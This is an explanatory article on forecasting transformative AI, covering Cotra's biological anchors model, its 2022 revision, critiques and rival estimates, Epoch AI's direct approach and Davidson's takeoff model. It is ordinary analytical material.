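Cotra's own median for this anchor is 3 × 10^34, about a seventh of that. She combined whole probability distributions by simulation, so her median doesn't have to equal the product of the central values. A horizon of 32 seconds would make either figure a thousand times smaller, and a horizon of one year would make it a thousand times larger.

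Cotra derived the central value for model size from the brain's computing speed, using the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks. The result is slightly below the number of synapses in the human brain, though she did not base it on a synapse count. A developer who found a design with fewer parameters for the same computation would need less data.

The exponent of 0.8 drew on the scaling experiments by Kaplan and colleagues. According to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, Hoffmann's later rule corresponds to an exponent of 1. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need 6 × 10^15 data points, nine times as many as in the calculation above, so the threshold would rise by about one order of magnitude.

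Cotra also used the formula to check her view against the AI of 2020, which could not yet learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed this skill would require a model with 3 billion parameters, a horizon of one hour, and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, which is between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million. The skill was not worth that much to anyone, so its absence did not count against her view.

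### The six anchors

For all three horizon lengths, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would be a neural network somewhat larger than the brain. She also added three anchors based on other biological quantities.

| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's computing speed, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
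| Genome | Brain's computing speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's computing speed, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's computing speed, with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | | 10% |

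The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. If compute grew tenfold a year, as in the earlier example, it would reach the lifetime and evolution thresholds 13 years apart. Cotra assumed much slower growth, so in her model they are several decades apart.

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models needed far more experience than people to learn comparable skills. That gives 10^27, and a later adjustment raised it to 10^28. She considered this anchor unlikely because large companies could already have afforded much of the range it covers, and none had produced a transformative model.

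The genome anchor takes its parameter count from the 750 million bytes in human DNA. It assumes a long horizon, 1 to 32 years, because a genome's success became clear only after a generation. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design a network with so few parameters and so much computation. If they could, a model that learned video games like a person should have cost only $2 million to $3 million to train, yet nobody had built one. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess about how much of a normal network's training would need long horizons.

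The evolution anchor multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation that all the animals alive at once performed per second. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and performed 10,000 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. That gives 10^25 FLOP/s, or 10^41 FLOP over the whole period. She said she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She expected researchers to be more efficient than evolution, which used larger populations than necessary and selected animals on very noisy evidence.

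Before combining the anchors, Cotra adjusted them because no one had yet trained a transformative model. AlphaStar had used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough for a transformative model, some company would have trained one. She therefore set the probability of any requirement below 10^23 to zero and reduced the probabilities between 10^23 and 10^27, by less at higher values. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's, but hardly affected the others.

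Cotra's weights are her judgements of how likely each anchor is to describe the least compute that would be enough to train transformative AI. She put 90 per cent on the evolution anchor or less compute being enough, and 80 per cent on the long-horizon anchor or less. Of that 80, she gave 35 to the three lowest anchors together and 30 to the medium horizon, her favourite, which left 15 for the long horizon. She could imagine a reasonable person raising the 10 per cent for "none of these" to 25, but could not see how anyone would defend 50. By her estimate, training AlphaStar used less computation than a second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the jellyfish-like animals that first had neurons.

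All these weights are subjective. Cotra gave reasons for each, but she did not derive the weights from experiments or data, and she said that the division among the anchors depended on intuitions that differ from person to person.

### What developers could afford

Cotra defined the compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods. She then estimated how quickly better methods would reduce it and how much compute a developer could buy. She spent much less time on these trends than on the anchors.

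| Trend | Assumed rate | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Compute required halves every 2 to 3.5 years | A total gain of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor |
| Hardware price | Cost of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years | About six orders of magnitude |
| Willingness to spend | $1 billion on the largest training run in 2025, then doubling about every 2 years | 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy |

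Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in image recognition had halved every 16 months. She chose a slower rate for transformative models because researchers can improve directly on a well-defined test like image recognition. Nobody had yet trained a transformative model, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly, from better methods for other tasks.

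Cotra based her hardware forecast on the slower fall in prices of recent years. She expected a one-off gain from chips designed for AI and thought that new technologies, such as optical computing, might keep prices falling in the longer term. Hadshar notes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra considered these the least robust numbers in the report, especially after 2040.

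Cotra estimated spending by asking what companies and governments could pay. She expected the amount spent on a single training run to grow rapidly to $1 billion by 2025, and thought that a company convinced it could build a transformative model might spend hundreds of billions by 2040. For the upper limit, she looked at national projects such as the Apollo programme. Once spending reached that limit, it would grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 per cent a year.

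These assumptions imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches its limit. Hardware and algorithms each contribute a factor of about 1.3, and spending contributes about 1.4. Growth slows to about 1.8-fold a year once spending can rise only as fast as GDP, which happens in the early 2040s if the United States has the largest economy.

### Combining the two sides

For any year, the model compares the compute a developer can afford with the amount each anchor requires after algorithmic progress. The probability that enough compute is available is

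P(year) = sum over all anchors of (weight × probability that the requirement is affordable)

A rough calculation for 2050 shows how this works. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025. If the price then halved ten times by 2050, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10^20. If the US economy grew 3 per cent a year from $21 trillion in 2020, one per cent of it in 2050 would be about $510 billion, enough to buy 2 × 10^32 FLOP. If better algorithms also cut the compute required a thousandfold, that amount would achieve as much as 2 × 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods.

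That exceeds the medians of the four anchors with the lowest compute requirements, which together have 65 per cent of the weight. The probability for 2050 is lower than 65 per cent because each anchor is a wide distribution. The medium-horizon anchor, for example, leaves a substantial chance that the requirement is more than ten times its median. The long-horizon and evolution anchors add a little to the probability, since either requirement might be far below its median.

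With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the full model gives a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 46 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, according to Hadshar. The probability passes 50 per cent in 2052. Cotra's forecast for transformative AI itself was 2050, and Epoch AI explains that she chose a round number to avoid suggesting too much precision. Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, rounds differently and gives about 50 per cent by 2055.

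The two dates also mark different events. The model estimates when a developer could afford the final training run, but transformative AI might arrive later if developers lacked suitable data or governments restricted AI. It might arrive earlier if researchers found a cheaper approach than training one giant model. Cotra thought the model's probabilities were probably too high for the next few years, when there would be little time to remove other obstacles, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would have had decades to find other routes. She judged that these errors roughly cancelled out at the median.

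Each anchor corresponds to a different hypothesis about AI. If the lifetime anchor is right, machines can learn nearly as efficiently as children, and by the same rough arithmetic its median requirement becomes affordable in the late 2020s. If the short-horizon anchor is right, something like GPT-3 could become transformative mostly by getting larger, and the median requirement becomes affordable in the mid-2030s. The genome and medium-horizon medians follow in the 2040s. The date moves to about 2060 if a model must practise for a subjective year to get each piece of useful feedback, and to the 2070s if developers have to repeat most of the work of evolution. Cotra assumed that if no anchor is high enough, transformative AI will not arrive this century.

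The scenarios differ mainly in how much computation they assume is needed to train transformative AI. Algorithms improve at somewhat different rates under different anchors, but chip prices and spending follow the same path in all of them. A reader who accepts that path can replace Cotra's weights on the anchors and get a new forecast without changing anything else. Someone certain of the short-horizon anchor would expect transformative AI about 25 years earlier than someone certain of the long-horizon one, even if they agreed about chip prices and spending.

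Cotra published conservative and aggressive alternatives to her best-guess inputs to show how much the result could vary. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her best guess gave an 18 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and an 80 per cent chance by 2100. For the same years, her conservative inputs gave 2 per cent and 60 per cent, and her aggressive inputs gave 45 per cent and 90 per cent.

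The model's results also depend on its growth assumptions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, about several of the same trends. Their median forecasts implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years, starting from $35 million in 2024. When Hadshar put these figures and the superforecasters' forecast of algorithmic progress into Cotra's model, without changing her anchors, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell to about 20 per cent and the median moved to around 2090. Slower growth in spending had the largest effect.

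### The revision of 2022

Cotra worked on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, finishing a month after the release of GPT-3. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives her original forecast as roughly a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By August 2022 she had revised the median to about 2040.

| By | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2022 |
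|---|---|---|
| 2030 | | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | | About 50% |
| 2050 | About 50% | 60% |

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave three main reasons for the change. She had lowered the bar for transformative AI, so a less capable model might be enough. She also thought it more likely that developers could train such a model with short horizons, which in her framework can reduce the training compute required by several orders of magnitude. And AI had improved surprisingly fast since 2020.

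She also corrected her estimate of hardware prices. In 2020 she had based it on NVIDIA's V100 chip, but its successor, the A100, was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, but big companies paid two to three times less. She had also assumed that training runs would use a third of a chip's peak speed, and by 2022 they were reaching about half. Together these corrections raised her forecast for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. At the growth rates in her model, this gain brings her forecast date forward by between two and a half and four years, so it could explain only part of the ten-year change.

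Cotra also saw reasons to expect a later date, though the faster progress outweighed them. She now thought a $1 billion training run by 2025 less likely than she had in 2020. Governments might regulate AI, developers would have to raise enormous sums, and even a very capable model might take time to affect the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, judged that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible, though it credited the 2020 report with anticipating how much AI would improve with larger training runs.

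## Objections and rival estimates, 2020 to 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method of Cotra's report, while other critics accepted the method but questioned her inputs. In 2023, researchers published two estimates that used other methods and came to very different conclusions.

### Brains and watts

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected through imagined conversations with forecasters, from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. He argued that they had all made the same mistake by comparing the computation of brains and AI. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky expected brains and AI to use computation just as differently. He thought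 comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how either one uses it.

One difference he cited is that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain relies on billions of neurons working in parallel, whereas a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can do the work of a parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse is not generally true. A well-designed program might therefore need very few operations for some tasks that take the brain an enormous number.

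Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. In the waiting-time formula, R therefore falls as knowledge grows, but nobody can plot the curve. He thought that using several anchors and wide ranges did not help, because the average of irrelevant numbers is also irrelevant.

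Karnofsky's reply appears in *Biological Anchors*, a review that Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2022. Karnofsky said he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if power were related to AI's abilities in the way computation is. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power and show insect-like abilities at about the power an insect uses, and no better measure could be available.

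The reply gives a good reason to measure AI progress in compute, but a weaker reason to place the threshold near the brain. Kaplan's experiments linked compute to loss but did not show how low the loss must be for a model to do a scientist's job. The brain's operations per second cannot be used to find that level of loss unless AI uses its operations about as well as the brain does.

Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 fits it exactly. Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts and found that the trend line fitted it poorly. When he excluded forecasts of dates after 2100, a cutoff he admitted was arbitrary, the fit improved and the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Even a perfect fit would show only that forecasters tend to give similar answers, which is a reason to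 be suspicious of Cotra's date but doesn't identify a flaw in her calculation.

### New methods

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years. Yudkowsky thought progress came instead from changes of method that no steady rate can describe. He tested the assumption against past progress. If algorithms had improved by a factor of only about 50 since 2006, researchers using the methods of 2006 and 50 times the compute should have been able to match any AI of 2021. With 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, they should have been able to build a program that played Go at a professional level. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because the methods of 2006 could not use that much compute. The winners of a $1 million machine-learning prize in 2007 combined 107 separate models because they had no standard way to get better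 results from a single, much larger one.

Alexander's review collects several replies. Mark Xu suggested that each algorithm improves with more compute only within a certain range, and that returns fall steeply above it. On this view, a new algorithm matters mainly because it lets researchers use the next batch of hardware. Carl Shulman added that researchers tend to develop new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with them. He argued that forecasters should give compute the most attention because it had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few orders of magnitude.

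According to Paul Christiano, a team with modern software could have won the 1995 world computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, hardware contributed more than software to progress in chess. But Christiano pointed out that the answer changes if the goal is to match the best chess programs of 2015, because the old programs could not have reached that level on any realistic amount of hardware.

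These replies concede that compute cannot substitute for a missing algorithm. Cotra's model assumes only that researchers will find suitable algorithms soon after the hardware arrives. Vanessa Kosoy, who had raised the same objection as Yudkowsky, still thought it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms. Charlie Steiner argued that software might change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

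A change of method could also delay AGI or increase the compute it requires. Neural networks take far more compute to train than Moravec's programs would have needed, and the next method might take even more. Yudkowsky had his imaginary opponents raise this point and conceded part of it. He concluded that the anchors provide very little information about the date. Separately, he argued from his own view of AI, which does not depend on the anchors, that Cotra's dates are too late.

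Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date treats evolution and a single brain as two ends of a scale of computation. Researchers who knew nothing about designing minds might have to repeat evolution, which he estimated would take about 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, had already cut that by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected further discoveries to bring the number closer to the computation of one brain. He did not think anyone could tell how quickly this would happen, so his argument does not yield a date even if he was right that the required computation would keep falling.

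### Moore's law and fixed inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist accepted compute as a measure but thought that Cotra's long calculation obscured a simple assumption. If hardware keeps improving at the pace of Moore's law, the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors at a lower cost, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost anything, even a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist pointed out that the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 falls from 78 per cent with Cotra's full hardware forecast to 34 per cent with no hardware improvement.

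Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits the Earth, and that Cotra's model is useful because it calculates a date once a reader grants them. How much the objection matters also depends on the date being forecast. Over 75 years, cheaper hardware accounts for more than half of the 78 per cent. Between 2025 and 2035, hardware prices in Cotra's model would halve four times, which would contribute 1.2 of the roughly four orders of magnitude by which effective compute would grow. A forecast for 2035 therefore depends much more on spending and algorithms than on hardware prices.

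Nostalgebraist also objected that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs. She had spent the least time on her forecast of algorithmic progress, which rested on one paper about image recognition. Nostalgebraist mentioned this point almost in passing, but by 2026 Astral Codex Ten described it as the report's most important error.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities such as the halving time of compute prices and the rate of algorithmic progress, rather than probability distributions that change over time. For example, developers with eight orders of magnitude to cover would need 20 years at Cotra's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, but between 13 and 27 years if the true rate might be anywhere from twofold to fourfold. A model with a fixed growth rate leaves out this uncertainty,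 even if it uses a wide distribution for the threshold.

Cotra's conservative and aggressive inputs partly address this objection. If a reader gives her best guess half the weight and each alternative a quarter, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 rises from 18 to 21 per cent, and the chance by 2100 falls from 80 to about 78. Averaging over her alternatives therefore changes little at those dates. Hobbhahn's objection is stronger if the true growth rates could lie well outside the range she considered, and he expected faster algorithmic progress than she had assumed.

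### The cost of an environment

Cotra's evolution anchor counts only the computation inside animals' nervous systems. Critics pointed out that nervous systems respond to their surroundings, so rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, just as a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. Nobody knows how detailed that world would have to be. The video game Minecraft runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, whereas a faithful model of the Earth might be beyond any supercomputer.

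Cotra had considered the computation needed to simulate the environment and thought it would probably be less than that needed to run the animals' brains. She noted that game-playing AI systems use roughly as much computation as the games they play. A rough calculation supports her view. If researchers used 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s for the environment, less than half of her 10^25 for the animals' brains, they would have about 10^10 FLOP/s for each square metre of the Earth's surface. A ten-metre square would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a good graphics card provides.

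The result is much worse if each animal needs its own detailed surroundings. Dividing the same budget among Cotra's 10^21 worm-like animals leaves only 4,000 FLOP/s for each. Giving each animal 10^11 FLOP/s would raise the whole anchor by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP.

Counting the compute needed to simulate the environment in which evolution took place would have little effect on Cotra's median date. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10 per cent and gives about an even chance of transformative AI this century, so removing it would lower the probability for 2100 by about 5 percentage points. The objection matters more to people who treat 10^41 FLOP as an amount of compute that would surely be enough. If simulating the environment takes a lot of compute, that figure could be millions of times too low.

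### What a bound can support

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one giant training run, and he agreed that compute was probably not the only obstacle. He contrasted the report with climate models, which try to include every major influence on future temperatures. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter, so it cannot identify the most likely year. Karnofsky used it instead to decide which probabilities were reasonable.

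| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

Karnofsky argues for the later dates on the grounds that developers will have plenty of compute by then and decades to solve other problems. In Cotra's model, they can afford the median requirement of the long-horizon anchor by about 2060 and that of the evolution anchor well before 2100. If Karnofsky would feel "mild surprise" at an event not happening, he would normally give the event a probability of 60 to 65 per cent. He lowered this to 50 per cent for 2060 because he thought that such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

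A bound of this kind rests on a simple inequality:

P(transformative AI by a given year) ≥ P(enough compute by then) × P(developers have made it work by then, given enough compute)

Cotra's model estimates only the probability that developers will have enough compute. That probability is 78 per cent by 2100, so Karnofsky's figure of two in three follows if developers with enough compute have at least an 85 per cent chance of success. Someone who puts that chance at 50 per cent still gets 39 per cent, above the lowest figure Karnofsky found reasonable. To get below one in three, a sceptic who accepts Cotra's compute forecast has to think developers will probably fail even with enough compute. By 2036 the probability of enough compute is 18 per cent, so Karnofsky's minimum of 10 per cent requires a chance of success of at least 56 per cent.

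Yudkowsky disputed the second factor. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far above GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. If so, plentiful compute would not be enough, and the bound would fail. Karnofsky thought something close to existing designs would probably work. By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that the scaling laws had mostly held and that the kind of change in method Yudkowsky expected had not happened, which favours Karnofsky on this point.

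The inequality gives a minimum probability but no maximum, because transformative AI could arrive long before developers can afford the expensive method if a cheaper one exists. Karnofsky's upper limits, such as 50 per cent for 2036, therefore need separate arguments. He argued that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and training tasks, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a completely new approach so soon. He also accepted that Cotra's report gives people who expect AGI early on other grounds no reason to change their minds. As a bound, the report answers someone who thinks transformative AI this century is far-fetched much better than it answers Yudkowsky.

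### Epoch AI's direct approach

In 2023, Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the threshold without measuring the brain. Its "direct approach" starts from a language model's excess loss, the part of the loss above the constant 1.69 in Hoffmann's formula. Excess loss measures how far the model's predictions differ from the real pattern of human writing.

Imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. An ideal judge knows exactly how likely each writer is to produce each token. The excess loss is then the average amount of evidence that the judge gains from each token of human writing. Starting from even odds, the judge needs evidence of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, to be 90 per cent sure. The number of tokens required is therefore roughly

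tokens needed ≈ 2.2 / excess loss

Chinchilla has an excess loss of about 0.25, so an ideal judge could identify its text as machine-written after about nine tokens. Human judges are far less perceptive and need longer texts, so the method multiplies the ideal judge's token count by a factor.

If a judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, even after reading them in full, the model can presumably do whatever scientific work goes into writing them. The compute needed to train such a model is an upper bound on the compute needed to train one that can do that work, because a model might do good science while still writing in a recognisably different style.

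For example, a model can deceive an ideal judge for the length of a 10,000-token paper only if its excess loss is no more than 2.2 / 10,000, or 0.00022. If human judges need ten times as much text to detect the model, its excess loss can be ten times as high. Hoffmann's formula then gives the combination of parameters and data that reaches that loss with the least compute.

| Text a human judge needs, relative to an ideal judge | Permitted excess loss | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
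|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.00022 | 3 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^43 |
| 10 times | 0.0022 | 3 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^19 | 10^37 |
| 100 times | 0.022 | 4 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^30 |

Each tenfold change in the judge's ability, or in the length of the text, moves the threshold by about six and a half orders of magnitude. The results in the table span 13 orders of magnitude, as many as the medians of Cotra's anchors do. A forecaster also has to decide how long a piece of work the model must imitate, which is a new form of the horizon length assumption.

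The method has the advantage that researchers can measure its inputs, by training models and by testing how well people recognise machine-written text. But it extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the experiments behind it. Training Hoffmann's largest models took less than 10^24 FLOP. With Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues' later corrections to the constants, the figure for an ideal judge falls from 4 × 10^43 to 6 × 10^39. The excess loss in that row is also so small that a tiny error in the constant 1.69 would exceed it.

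The result is also doubtful as an upper bound. A finished paper omits most of the failed experiments and discarded ideas behind it, and a model could learn to write convincing papers without being able to make discoveries. A judge who only read the text might miss the difference, which checking the results would reveal. The amount of data required is another difficulty, since even the lowest row calls for about 1,000 times as much as Meta used for its smallest Llama 3 model.

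### Ten steps to less than 1 per cent

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited challenges to its views on AI. The judges' probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10 to 45 per cent. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a background in semiconductor physics. They listed ten things that would all have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities together.

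| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
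| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The steps depend on one another, and the calculation allows for this. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. If two steps each have a 50 per cent chance, but the second succeeds nine times in ten when the first does, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45 per cent. A forecaster who used 0.5 twice would get 25 per cent. The calculation therefore goes wrong if the forecaster estimates any of the ten probabilities without accounting for what success in the earlier steps implies.

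Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised this danger and adjusted several numbers. They assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power stations much faster than today's, and would face higher risks of war and regulation. Their figure for depressions looks less conditional. They assumed one depression every 200 years, which gives a 10 per cent chance over 20 years, and an even chance that a depression would delay AGI past 2043. They did not adjust this estimate for the earlier steps, although a world that has avoided a major war is less likely to suffer a depression. Correcting it would change little, because removing all risk of delay from a depression would raise the total only from 0.40 to 0.42 per cent.

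Small errors in the same direction can greatly change the total. If the chance of failure at every step were half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, the total would be 12 per cent, 30 times their result. They argued that getting above 10 per cent requires unreasonably high probabilities, but those halved failure rates still imply only a 58 per cent chance of low running costs and a 70 per cent chance of fast learning. If people have invented AGI algorithms by 2043, they have probably made rapid progress in general, and they might use AI to design better chips and robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected such help to be limited, mainly because physics constrains how energy-efficient chips can be.

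The lowest estimate in the table depends on a biological anchor. The paper it comes from puts the brain's computation at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15. On its figures, computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most about two, leaving a gap of three. It also gives an 80 per cent probability that AGI would need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. A bell curve with that spread gives a 17 per cent chance that AGI needs enough less computation than the brain to close the gap, similar to the paper's 16 per cent. Using Carlsmith's estimate instead turns the gap into a surplus of two or three orders of magnitude, which raises this probability to about 80 per cent and the paper's overall estimate to 2 per cent.

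Much of the remaining difference comes from the definition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders required AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less and on a large scale. Without the requirement for robots, their total would be 0.67 per cent. Their first two steps, inventing AGI algorithms that can learn faster than people, have a joint probability of 24 per cent, which is well inside the range the contest's judges gave for AGI.

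## Models in which AI speeds up AI research, 2023 to 2025

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development, even in years when it is almost able to do the research itself. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, dropped that simplification in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the organization published in 2023. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. To answer this, he needed a second, lower threshold and a way to calculate how much AI would help with research between the two.

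### From one threshold to a range

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His upper threshold is the effective compute needed to train it, and his best guess is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. For AI that can perform 20 per cent of the tasks, his best guess is 10^32 FLOP. He calls the ratio between the two the effective FLOP gap. His best guess for the gap is therefore four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

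The percentages weight tasks by their economic value, measured by what people earned doing them in 2020. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) classes work as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or if the brain does it. This includes a plumber's diagnosis of a fault but not the physical repair. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year. Readily automating the task also requires enough inference compute to replace everyone who does it.

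Davidson admits that 20 per cent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A single success, such as self-driving vehicles, might account for 5 per cent, and AI that could do 50 per cent might already be close to transformative. He estimates that AI at the 20 per cent level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

He drew on several kinds of evidence to estimate the gap:

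| Evidence | Gap it suggests, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI, given the requirement for AGI | Less than about 9 |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | About 5 |
| Brain size and ability in people and animals | About 2 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Smaller than otherwise |
| Long-horizon training needed only for the hardest tasks | More than 5 |
| Davidson's overall judgement | About 4 |

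All of this evidence is weak. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, a 90,000-fold increase in compute. His estimate from brains uses data suggesting that a 10 per cent larger brain adds about 5 IQ points. Extrapolated to a brain ten times as large, this gives about 120 points, which he thought would be enough. A model ten times as large might take 100 times as much compute to train, so this estimate puts the gap at 100-fold. But AI can be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it might automate a fifth of the economy long before it could do the rest.

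### The loop

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, repeats the same calculation at each step in time:

1. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and the dollars spent on the largest training run.
2. **Automation.** The result determines the share of tasks that AI can perform, which rises from 20 per cent at 10^32 FLOP to 100 per cent at 10^36.
3. **Output.** When AI automates some tasks, people move to the others, and AI can do far more of the automated work than people did. If x is the share automated, Davidson estimates that output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. For half of all tasks, that is between 2 and 8.
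4. **Investment.** A richer economy spends more on computing. Once AI can automate about 6 per cent of tasks, investors also "wake up" to its potential. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then roughly triples each year until it reaches a limit, and global spending on computing doubles about every three years.
5. **Research.** More money and AI labour produce better chips and algorithms, which increase effective compute at the next step.

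The upper limit in the third step depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. If extra work on automated tasks could hardly make up for a shortage of work on the human ones, the gain would stay close to 1/(1 − x). Davidson uses the same reasoning for research, where tasks such as building equipment or running large experiments can also cause delays.

### The growth equation

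To turn research into better technology, Davidson used a semi-endogenous growth model, a standard tool in economics. Progress is endogenous because it results from research inside the model. The "semi" refers to the fact that each improvement makes the next one harder, so progress slows unless research effort keeps growing. In the notation of *GATE*, which uses the same kind of equation, software improves according to

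(dS/dt) / S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

The symbols mean the following:

- S is software efficiency, the number of effective FLOP that one physical FLOP provides.
- t is time, so dS/dt is the rate at which S is rising, and dividing by S gives its proportional growth rate.
- I is the research input in a given year, measured in labour or money.
- λ sets how much faster progress becomes with more research. If it is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the growth rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
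- φ sets how quickly improvements become harder to find. A positive value means that progress slows as S rises.
- θ is a constant that makes the equation match past growth.

The same equation applies to hardware, with H, the computation that a dollar buys, replacing S. Hardware has its own values for θ, φ, λ and I.

The ratio λ/φ gives the returns to research. Davidson's estimates imply that each doubling of cumulative research spending produces about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar and 1.25 doublings of software efficiency.

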